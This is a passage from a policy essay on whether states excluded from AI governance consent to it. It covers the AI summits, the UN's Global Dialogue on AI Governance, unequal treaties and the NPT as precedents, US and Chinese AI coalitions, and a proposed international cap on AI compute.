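That may be true only of a country like India, which has a huge market, many engineers and AI companies of its own. Rwanda is a more encouraging example for smaller states. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes an April 2025 summit in Kigali that drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. It produced an Africa Declaration on AI, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. African governments had a real part in writing the declaration, but it places no commitments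 on the countries that build frontier models.

### From catastrophe to development

The summits' main subject changed as they grew. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' text, six in the Paris declaration and none in New Delhi's. The Bletchley text already included a paragraph on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, and Paris added jobs, energy use and digital divides. The New Delhi declaration was mostly about these subjects and covered risk only in a short passage on "secure and trusted AI".

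People who welcome the change can argue that the early agenda reflected the worries of countries with frontier laboratories. Governments elsewhere had more immediate questions, such as whether they could afford AI and whether it would work in their languages. The New Delhi summit made some progress on the language question. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, promised to improve testing across underrepresented languages and cultures. If they keep that promise, the testing will also be safety work, because it may catch failures that a test designed by two great powers would miss.

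Others will think the summits have lost their purpose. Velasco and colleagues had warned before Paris that universal membership could dilute the summits' focus, and that no other forum specialised in the most capable systems. The first two summits had produced safety institutes, an international scientific report and safety commitments from sixteen companies. The New Delhi declaration contains the word "voluntary" ten times and mostly takes note of platforms and guidelines. If the summits did lower the risk of a catastrophe, the newly invited countries are also worse off when the summits stop trying to do so.

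The agenda was diluted, but the newcomers do not seem to be responsible. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Chile had all signed texts full of safety language at Bletchley and in Seoul. Two of the founding governments, Britain and the United States, changed course. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States turned its institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither had signed the Paris text. Britain complained that it was unclear on global governance and did not do enough about national security, while the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, wanted more attention to AI's opportunities.

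The summit agendas also depended on the hosts. France and India chose broader agendas than Britain had, and probably would have done so even with half as many guests. Yet even in India, the working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tests for countries in the Global South. The declaration instead includes a "Trusted AI Commons". No published draft shows who wanted the word "Safety" removed.

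### Whether attending changed the text

Two drafts that EU officials circulated to member governments show how much the texts changed at the end. The first, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is dated 10 February, nine days before the New Delhi declaration. It has "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsing countries. Otherwise it matches the final text almost word for word, apart from spelling and grammar corrections.

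The Paris statement was nearly as settled before the summit opened on 10 February 2025. The EU's governments had already approved their endorsement in a written vote that ended on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the version of 7 February. After that version, the negotiators replaced one sentence about existing work on AI governance and added footnotes.

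So hardly anything that delegates said in Paris or New Delhi can have affected what their governments signed. Any influence came earlier, while the host was consulting on drafts. The New Delhi draft is marked "revised", which suggests that some consultation took place. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits India and the African Union with an active role in shaping the Paris outcome. The Paris statement cites the African Union's AI strategy and mentions the Kigali summit as a coming milestone. These are minor traces of influence, because they required no concessions from the other signatories.

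Better evidence would be a weaker state's request that made it into the final text despite a stronger state's resistance. Mexico's amendments to the NPT are one example, which historians can trace in the negotiating records. No comparable record has been published for the AI summits. A government such as Kenya's or Chile's could fill part of the gap by publishing the comments it sent to the host.

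For now, a state's influence over the summit texts is clearest when it refuses to sign one. After Britain stayed out of the Paris statement, its prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that it would sign only initiatives in its national interest. A year later, Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi text, which was non-binding and did not contain the word "safety". India may well have written it with them in mind. A host seems very unlikely to do the same for a small state such as Fiji.

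A list of signatories can also leave out countries that helped negotiate the text. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, but none of them had signed it by July 2025. They argue that countries outside the West should help originate agreements, and that an invitation to sign a finished text is not real inclusion. Many of the New Delhi signatories may have had no say in the text they signed, which by this standard would not be real inclusion.

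### Forums with a seat for every state

The usual measure of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of them. Those 118 included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but no state in the western group.

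Only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, but no others could have, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which nearly every country had taken part. The count of 118 countries that had joined none of the seven is therefore a fair measure of absence from groups with limited membership, but not from all discussion of AI.

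Nobody seems to have redone the full count. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) still uses the figure of 118. It adds a narrower finding from a 2025 index that only six of the 40 countries surveyed had signed all five main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety.

The New Delhi declaration allows a rough update of the advisory body's count of 118 states that were in none of the initiatives it sampled. In 2024 the body found six African states, eight from Latin America and the Caribbean, and ten from the Asia-Pacific group in at least one initiative. The declaration has 12, 10 and 24 signatories from those groups, so at least 6, 2 and 14 must be new, even if every state that had joined something before signed again. Adding New Delhi to the sample would cut the count by at least 22, or almost a fifth, to 96 or fewer, although most of the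 new signatories may have had no hand in writing the declaration.

In 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that avoid the problem of who gets invited. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every UN member and held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 members. Its co-chairs were El Salvador and Estonia, neither of which would likely qualify as a leading AI nation. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the session that AI was too consequential for a few to shape.

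The second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who wrote their first report in three months. They warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres also put safety first among four priorities for the Dialogue. This suggests that a forum can widen its membership without pushing safety aside, because the forum with the widest membership took it up less than five months after the New Delhi declaration dropped the word "safety".

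The Dialogue gives every government a chance to speak, so it has more input legitimacy than any of the summits had. But it is only a forum for discussion, and nothing obliges the United States or China to bring their plans to it or to change them afterwards.

The UN advisory body had suggested a more practical use for such a forum, in which governments would voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. This would be slower than the US–China incident channel, but a country such as Australia could report its own incidents and hear about those of others. The main themes of the Geneva session were opportunities and risks, AI divides, international cooperation and human oversight, so incident reports had no session of their own. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, its first meeting since Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel. Other governments could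 ask there what the two countries count as an incident.

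## Joining later under pressure

A great-power AI pact could start with two signatories and eventually have nearly two hundred. Its founders would then say that the world had agreed to it, as defenders of the NPT say of that treaty. Accession means joining a treaty after others have negotiated it. It is good evidence of agreement if a government could have stayed out with little harm to itself, but much weaker evidence if the founders deliberately made refusal harmful. China, for example, spent a century under treaties that it signed because refusing had become too dangerous.

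### What China signed

Britain won the First Opium War in 1842 and dictated the Treaty of Nanjing, which gave it Hong Kong and opened Chinese ports to its merchants. France, the United States, Russia, Japan and others later obtained treaties of their own, and Japan and Siam (now Thailand) had to sign similar ones. *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?* (Craven, 2005) describes their common terms. China could charge only a flat 5 percent duty on most imports. Foreigners answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts, a privilege that Chinese people abroad did not get in return. The treaties had no time limit, and most entitled each power to any privilege that China gave another.

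That last clause made the treaties very hard to undo one at a time. When the United States gave up its treaty limits on Chinese tariffs in July 1928, Japan dismissed the agreement as an "empty gesture".

These became known as unequal treaties, meaning treaties that a much stronger power imposes and whose obligations fall mainly on the weaker side. Craven finds three complaints in the Chinese, Japanese and Siamese protests: the treaties kept their countries in an inferior position by limiting control over their own territory, foreign powers had obtained them by coercion, and nearly all the rights went to one side. The coercion was not always deliberate. In 1854 Japanese officials offered a British admiral an agreement because they thought his squadron had come to Nagasaki to demand one, though he seems only to have wanted Japan to stay neutral in Britain's war with Russia.

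Western governments justified their consular courts in China by pointing to torture and corruption in the country's legal system. In treaties of 1902 and 1903, Britain, the United States and Japan promised to give up their courts once China had reformed its law. A conference in Washington repeated the promise in 1922, but the commission it set up reported in 1926 that it could not recommend immediate abolition. The governments that held these courts also decided when China had reformed enough for them to be abolished.

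China tried other ways out of its treaties. It petitioned the League of Nations, with very little success. In 1926 it unilaterally ended its 1865 treaty with Belgium, and Belgium sued at the Permanent Court of International Justice. China refused to take part, and the two governments eventually settled. Germany had already signed what *informal empire*, a research note on a University of Vienna blog, calls the Chinese Republic's first formally equal treaty with a European great power in 1921, but Germany had just lost a war. Britain and the United States gave up their consular courts in 1943. Craven attributes this mainly to Japan's invasion of China, which had left the courts with little purpose.

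The treaties did China some good by encouraging legal reform, and *China in the age of unequal treaties* argues that the usual account of more than five hundred national humiliations hinders a critical look at how the system worked. But a country can benefit from an arrangement without having agreed to it, so the reforms are a reason to judge the results less harshly but don't make China's signature in 1842 more voluntary.

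### What the law counts as coercion

For most of this period, a treaty signed under threat of force was valid in international law. The American jurist Henry Wheaton, whose textbook was used by advisers to the Chinese and Japanese governments, accepted that duress made a private contract void. He thought peace treaties had to be different, because otherwise wars could end only in the "utter subjugation and ruin of the weaker party". If the losing side could later void the treaty, the victor would have less reason to accept its surrender.

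The rule changed after the UN Charter banned most uses of force. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has two articles on coercion. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the person who signed, for example by holding a diplomat's family hostage. Article 52 covers threats against the state itself, and makes a treaty void if another state procured it "by the threat or use of force" in violation of the Charter's principles.

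Both articles are narrow. Article 52 does not apply to force that the Charter allows, so a country that repels an invasion may still impose terms on the invader. The evidence of coercion must also be strong. Iceland complained that British warships had been near its coast when it made a fisheries agreement with Britain, but in 1973 the International Court of Justice held that their presence did not prove coercion. Japanese officials could not have challenged their 1854 treaty on these grounds.

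Many newly independent countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. While governments were still discussing the draft, a majority of a sub-committee of the Asian-African legal body now called AALCO favoured adding the words "or by economic or political pressure". The Japanese member preferred the original text, although Japan had once been subjected to unequal treaties (and had later imposed some on China).

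Nineteen states, most of them African and Asian, proposed a similar change against economic and political pressure at the treaty conference in Vienna in 1968. They probably had the votes to pass it. Western governments warned that such a vague rule would unsettle existing treaties and might keep important countries out of the convention. Under some political pressure, the sponsors withdrew the amendment without a vote and accepted a separate declaration instead.

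The declaration, which the United Nations (1969) circulated to its members, condemns pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" to make a state conclude a treaty against its free consent. But it is not part of the convention, and it does not specify what happens to a treaty obtained this way. An accompanying resolution asked governments only to publicize it as widely as possible. The preamble to the United Nations' *1970 Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) also recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion, but only coercion aimed at a state's political independence or territory.

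### Why the rule stayed narrow

Almost every peace or trade treaty involves pressure, because one government needs a market, a loan or an end to a war more than the other does. Lucius Caflisch, a Swiss lawyer whom Craven quotes, thinks nobody can measure how equal a treaty is, partly because a government may accept a bad bargain in one agreement to get a good one in another. The British lawyer Ian Sinclair feared that a rule against economic pressure would invite challenges to any treaty between a developing and a developed country.

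Weaker countries might well lose most if agreements could be challenged because they were signed under pressure. If a government that borrowed during a currency crisis could later disown the agreement because it had been desperate, the next government in a crisis would struggle to find a lender, since lenders could not trust its promises. Signing also helps the weaker party because the same text formally binds the stronger one, whose conduct can then also count as a breach.

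A one-sided treaty is not always a bad one. States that join the Genocide Convention are not trading anything with each other, and an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe could reasonably require more of some countries than of others. Craven accepts this but adds that the history of unequal treaties makes it harder to believe powerful states when they say a rule serves everyone.

Craven mainly objects that, to keep the rule narrow, lawyers came to treat consent as a formal act, such as signing or ratifying, and stopped asking whether the state had agreed in any ordinary sense. This left complaints about pressure to politics, where powerful states can get out of a burdensome treaty but weak ones usually can't.

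The narrow rule is probably right for deciding which treaties are valid, since courts need something they can apply. But it makes validity a poor guide to legitimacy. If Washington and Beijing threatened to bomb a country's data centres unless it joined their pact, its signature might be void. A signature obtained by threatening to cut off the country's chips would almost certainly be valid, but it would be very weak evidence that the country accepted their right to make the rules.

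### Reluctant members of the NPT

Many countries were glad to join the NPT, but some of the most important signatures have a more complicated history.

South Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until April 1975. By then President Park Chung-hee had started a secret weapons programme and was trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent fuel. Canada and the United States made clear that reactor sales and financing depended on ratification. After South Korea ratified, American officials told Seoul that the French plant would endanger the wider relationship, including the alliance that protected the South from North Korea. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976.

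Taiwan ratified the NPT early, in January 1970, and American pressure came later. American officials made it stop work on extracting plutonium in the 1970s. They had its largest research reactor shut down in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of weapons work. Taiwan relied on the United States for arms and could hardly refuse. It lost its UN seat in 1971 and has had no vote at the NPT's conferences, so it follows the treaty's rules but has no part in reviewing them.

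Ukraine had more to bargain with. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Moscow kept the launch codes, and historians still argue over whether Ukraine could ever have made the weapons usable. The United States and Russia both wanted the warheads moved to Russia, and Western aid and good relations depended on it. Ukraine held out for nearly three years and obtained fuel for its power stations and security assurances. It joined the treaty on 5 December 1994, the same day that Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders and not to use economic coercion against it. Ukraine did not get the security it was promised. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022.

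In the late 1960s the People's Republic of China drew up a list of unequal treaties that, according to Craven, included the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China joined the treaty in March 1992, and France joined that August. Both entered as nuclear-weapon states, so their accession doesn't show that the lower class of membership, that of non-nuclear-weapon states, is acceptable.

In their 2015 article "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime", Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the NPT less as a bargain with the non-nuclear states than as collusion between the superpowers, each of which would restrain its own allies as long as the other did the same. This would explain why Washington pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan so hard not to build nuclear weapons, even though those weapons would have been aimed at its enemies.

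If the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to spread the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the number of parties partly reflects how many states they could pressure into joining. But some states supported it for their own reasons, including Ireland, which proposed the original ban, and Sudan, which backed the treaty in 1968. Collusion best explains the difficult cases, the countries whose signatures mattered most because they could have built a bomb.

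### A test for later consent

These cases suggest four things to ask about a government that joins an agreement it did not write.

The most important question is whether the founders deliberately made staying out worse. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing each with the normal course of events. An offer adds an option that leaves the other person better off than they would have been, while a threat makes an existing option worse. Brazil's renunciation of nuclear weapons made Argentina's own restraint more attractive without punishing anyone. Canada, by contrast, threatened to withhold reactor supplies that South Korea expected to receive.

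The comparison depends on what counts as normal, and governments will disagree about that. Washington might say that it never owed anyone reactor fuel or AI chips, so refusing to sell them is just declining to make an offer. That argument is reasonable when applied to a new customer, but less convincing for a country that has built hospitals, power grids or an industry around supplies it had good reason to expect would continue.

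A joiner's consent also means more if the state could change the terms, or at least get something in return for signing, as Ukraine did. The same is true if the state can leave later, because it then keeps choosing to stay, but the right to leave has to be usable. South Korea, for example, may legally withdraw from the NPT, but doing so would put its alliance with the United States at risk.

Finally, a joiner gains only if it is better off than it would have been had the agreement never existed. A state that signs to escape an embargo is better off than it would be under the embargo, but the founders created the embargo, so they can't take credit for lifting it.

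| Who joined | Was refusal made worse on purpose? | Could it change the terms? | Could it leave? | Did it gain, compared with no treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, from 1842 | Yes, mainly by war | Hardly; the other powers judged when it had reformed enough | Not for about a century | Some trade and legal reform, but it lost control of its tariffs and some of its courts |
| South Korea, NPT, 1975 | Yes, through reactor supplies | No, though it had a say in the extension of 1995 | Yes, at a risk to its alliance | Perhaps; North Korea also joined, then cheated and left |
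| Ukraine, NPT, 1994 | Partly | Not the treaty, but it won fuel and assurances | Yes, at a high diplomatic cost | It seemed so until 2014 |
| China and France, NPT, 1992 | Not to any great extent | No, but each gained a veto over amendments | Yes | Yes, through recognised status |

Pressure that does badly on this test may still be justified. Most people would be glad that someone pressed a military ruler in Seoul to give up a secret bomb. If a country were training an AI system that could kill people everywhere, others might be justified in cutting off its supply of chips until it stopped. But their justification would be the danger, and the founders would have to show that the danger was real. They could not use a signature obtained by threats as proof that the government agreed with them.

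### The draft letter of August 2026

The United States may already be putting this kind of pressure on countries over AI. In August 2026, Reuters reported on an internal State Department draft telling dozens of countries to choose between American and Chinese AI groupings. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats the main passages from the Reuters story.

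The draft letter is addressed to the 35 countries that signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. Some of them also belong to Pax Silica, a non-binding American framework on AI supply chains that nearly two dozen countries have joined since 2025. The letter says that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The obvious target is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July.

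It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. A month later, on 13 September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as "signaling" that membership of both might not be possible. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* likewise said that Kazakhstan was reportedly being asked to choose.

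According to RFE/RL, Kazakhstan is the only country to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese agreement. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that it was the first Central Asian country to enter Pax Silica. In *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, Haidar (2026) saw growing pressure on the country to choose between the two. For the other countries on the list, the letter would be a warning against joining something they had so far stayed out of. Its effect on them would be hard to detect, because a government can drop a plan to sign without announcing it.

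The clearest public reply came from Li Yong, a trade specialist on the Chinese side quoted by Qi and Yin, who called the tactics coercive and said Washington wanted "a divided AI world". The Next Web later counted 38 members in the Chinese organisation, so news of the draft did not stop it from growing, although the new members may have had little to lose by displeasing Washington.

On the first part of the test, the letter would deliberately make an existing option worse, because Kazakhstan now belongs to both groups and would have to give one up. The American side has a reasonable defence, because exclusive clubs are common. Members of the European Union can't negotiate their own trade deals with China, and a coalition that shares plans for protecting its chip supplies has some reason to keep out partners of the country it is protecting them from. But EU members knew the rule when they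 joined. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, was already discussing Kazakhstan's entry in June, before the Chinese agreement was signed in July. The draft, which Reuters saw in August, would retroactively interpret a supposedly non-binding declaration as a promise of exclusivity.

The letter also gives the governments it addresses little chance to change the terms. They could object once it arrived, but the published passages contain no invitation to negotiate. Leaving is easier because a non-binding framework creates no legal obligation to stay. Kazakhstan could withdraw from Pax Silica far more freely than China could from the Treaty of Nanjing.

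It is too early to say whether Kazakhstan has gained. Alimzhanov calls its accession "an investment signal", which is a forecast about what companies will do. The harm from exclusion is just as uncertain. If Pax Silica consists mostly of meetings, exclusion would hardly matter. But if membership becomes the way to get advanced chips, the letter would come close to the supply threats that South Korea faced in 1975.

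Article 52 would not help Kazakhstan, because nobody has threatened force. The 1969 declaration fits better because it condemns economic and political pressure over "any act relating to the conclusion of a treaty", which arguably includes pressure not to ratify one. Kazakhstan could quote the declaration in a reply but could do little else with it.

China has so far competed mainly by making offers. According to Qi and Yin, Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. A government that turns them down is no worse off than before. That could change once a country's officials and companies depend on Chinese systems, because a supplier can then threaten to withdraw what it first provided for free.

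If Kazakhstan now left the Chinese organisation, its place in Pax Silica would show that it valued American access more, not that it thought Washington had any right to make it choose. Even so, it would have chosen between two suppliers, each of which has to worry about driving customers to the other. A joint US–China pact would remove that check, because the two governments could set the same terms and the same penalty for refusing them, much as Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers did over nuclear weapons. A long list of later signatures would then be weaker evidence of consent than the shorter lists the two rivals are collecting now.

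## How excluded states resist, and what would bring them in

A government that had no say in an AI agreement can refuse to apply it, get its AI elsewhere, bargain with things the great powers need, or help found a competing institution. How well each option works depends on what the agreement needs from that country and whether the United States and China are still competing for its support.

### Refusing to comply

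Refusal works best against rules that need local enforcement. If Washington and Beijing wanted every data centre in the world to check its customers' identities, a government could pass the required law and never hire the inspectors. Other countries would struggle to tell whether it was unwilling to enforce the law or couldn't afford to. But quiet refusal does nothing against an export limit, because a seller can ship fewer chips without the buyer's help.

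A country can win better terms by openly refusing to join an agreement if its absence would seriously weaken it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first, and both were starting to make refrigerators for enormous populations, which could have undone the cuts elsewhere. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade with non-parties, which gave both countries another reason to join. A middle power that could train a dangerous model would have similar leverage over an AI treaty, but a country without that ability, such as Togo, would not.

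### Building AI at home or with others

A country with its own chips and models has less to fear from being cut off, but few countries can afford enough of them. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), in a report from the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, put India's stock at 38,000 AI chips in late 2025. They estimated that China had 110,000 chips comparable to the H100 and the United States had 850,000.

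Their rough forecasts of AI spending for the second half of the decade are less lopsided. They expect about $20 billion from India, $50–60 billion each from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and $147 billion from South Korea, compared with $350 billion from China and $1 trillion from the United States. Together, the four middle powers would spend roughly four-fifths as much as China but less than a third as much as the United States.

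Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the two leaders alone, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". The aim is to keep a choice between suppliers, which is much easier than overtaking them. The columnist Gideon Rachman is more doubtful in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He calls the Shenzhen summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling", and warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

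The spending forecasts also partly support Rachman, because the Gulf figures rely on joint investments with the United States. Chatham House presents the Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American data-centre project Stargate, as having aligned itself from a position of strength. That may be good business, but a data centre built with American partners would offer little protection from a pact that Washington had signed.

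Rachman is probably right about how dependent these countries are now, and Brookings is probably right about what would make them less dependent. The difficulty is getting them to act together. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths, since full independence is out of reach. One such partnership could combine Dutch chip-making machines, Korean memory and Indian engineers. But when the American-led Pax Silica framework expanded in June 2026, the Netherlands and Germany joined, while France called it an attempt to "colonize Europe". This account comes from a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in Chinese state media.

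A cheaper option is to use smaller models. Chatham House suggests that middle powers work with leading laboratories on distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation requires a large model, whose owner may object. American officials and companies already accuse China of distilling American models on a large scale.

A government can partly protect itself by storing copies of open-weight (downloadable) models now. But it would need engineers to fix their faults, and the copies would soon fall behind newer models. Chinese companies supply many of the cheapest ones, so a country that relies on them also relies on Beijing continuing to allow their release. A US–China pact on misuse might well restrict open-weight releases first, because neither government can monitor a model once others have copied it.

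### Playing the two blocs against each other

Kazakhstan has tried to avoid choosing a supplier. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, then to Shanghai three weeks later to join China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The country has about 21 million people, cheap electricity and minerals that AI hardware requires. Its government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion.

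Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing needs to court other countries because Washington already has a strong network of allies. This gives "swing countries" some power. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, agreed that Kazakhstan benefits from both sides but called its position "very precarious". The State Department's public line now resembles its draft letter of August. It said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" leaves some room, perhaps enough for a country that attends meetings in Shanghai but builds its data centres with American chips.

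Southeast Asian governments face a similar choice. Hass (2025), an American specialist on China, argues that being caught in the middle is uncomfortable but safer for them than seeming to belong to one side. A state can also copy European rules instead of either power's. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a conference paper on swing states, distinguishes the European model of AI governance from the American and Chinese ones. However, the European Union could not replace the chips that the state might lose.

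A state can hedge only between two rivals that both want something it has. A joint US–China pact would remove the rivalry. Kazakhstan has minerals and electricity to offer, but many poor countries have neither in useful quantities.

### Withholding minerals, machines, data or markets

Countries that control scarce supplies could try to use them as leverage, but the United States has been organising many of those countries into its own coalition. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, a Pax Silica agreement to coordinate the protection of AI supply chains.

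Reports differ on how many governments signed. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, counted nine. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing Reuters, names ten: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the State Department's statement names the same countries, so ten is the correct number. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, but it is unclear whether they did.

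The declaration covers much more than chips. Its "sensitive technologies" include materials, components and know-how, and its "critical infrastructure" includes ports, power systems and digital platforms. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said the signatories had agreed to share responsibility for securing all of this. A government that accepts that responsibility will find it harder to threaten to withhold its own machines or minerals from Washington. Some EU members also fear such broad rules could limit their freedom to regulate technology.

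So far these are political promises. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty duties, only five working groups. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of a planned $250 million Pax Silica fund the United States had committed. It also describes a proposed American system, starting in Panama, that would use AI to assess cargo and speed up qualifying shipments. If the system works, exporters outside the trusted group could face longer waits at ports whose rules they had no part in making.

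Withholding supplies can work when buyers have few alternatives. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 helped bring the United States to a truce in their trade war because China dominates the processing of those minerals. A country with a tenth of the market would mostly lose sales to its competitors. Chip-making machines are a better bargaining tool because so few companies make them, although the Netherlands, where the most advanced ones are made, would have to resist pressure from the United States, its main ally.

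A weaker country can sometimes do the same with information. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization, after an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the organisation's members adopted a framework under which companies that use such samples provide vaccines, medicines or other help in return. Indonesia got a fairer system, but withholding samples had made a dangerous virus harder to track for a time. A government that hid AI incidents to get a better deal could likewise make dangers harder to track.

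India's market is a safer bargaining tool. Waslekar and colleagues want India to use its customers, talent and data to demand reciprocity from foreign AI companies, and to require a national security report on every imported model. A company with hundreds of millions of Indian users would probably write the report. If it refused, India would have to decide whether to cut those users off.

### Founding a rival institution

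Xi presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its 29 founders in July 2026 included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

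Sudan and Togo had little chance of shaping an American or US–China arrangement, so they give up little by taking the seat that WAICO offers them. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries could not govern AI. But China, one of the two leading AI powers, founded WAICO and hosts its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as independent, though its members won't know how independent it is until most of them want something that Beijing doesn't.

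WAICO can help countries resist American rules, but it is much less useful against a joint US–China pact. If China agreed to limit chip sales to Vietnam, Vietnam could complain in Shanghai, but its complaint would go to a government that had agreed to the limit. The complaint might still embarrass China, which promotes WAICO as open and inclusive. Pax Silica has a similar problem on the American side. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but mentions criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

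An institution that neither power controls would be freer to criticise both. Its criticism could have an effect like that of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which damaged the nuclear powers' claim to general acceptance but did not reduce their arsenals.

### An inverse NPT

Excluded states could also propose a rule of their own. In *India's AI Gambit*, a mid-2025 essay, Waslekar urges India to rally developing countries behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement" that would cap computing power at 10²⁸ FLOP for training and 10²¹ for inference (running a finished model). The cap would last ten years at first, with reviews every five. Waslekar calls this an "inverse" NPT because it would in practice restrain only a few very ambitious companies, mostly American and Chinese.

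This is a clever answer to the charge of discrimination, because everyone would be subject to the same cap and the countries furthest ahead would reach it first. Waslekar puts the cap at 100,000 times the compute India's language models then used, which implies about 10²³ FLOP for those models. Money, energy, hardware and talent would limit India's progress long before the cap did.

The training cap probably binds nobody today. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP during 2027. Companies rarely publish these figures, so a company could be closer to that level than the trend suggests.

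The chip counts for late 2025 lead to a similar conclusion. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the rate the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes for an H100, a run of 10²⁸ operations would have taken all 850,000 American chips four and a half months, China's chips almost three years, and India's more than eight years.

The essay does not specify whether its inference cap of 10²¹ operations is a daily limit on a company or a limit on a single answer, so the cap cannot yet be judged. One H100 performs that many operations in under twelve days, so a daily limit on a company would close any service with more than about a dozen of these chips. A limit on a single answer would allow a very large model to write hundreds of millions of words.

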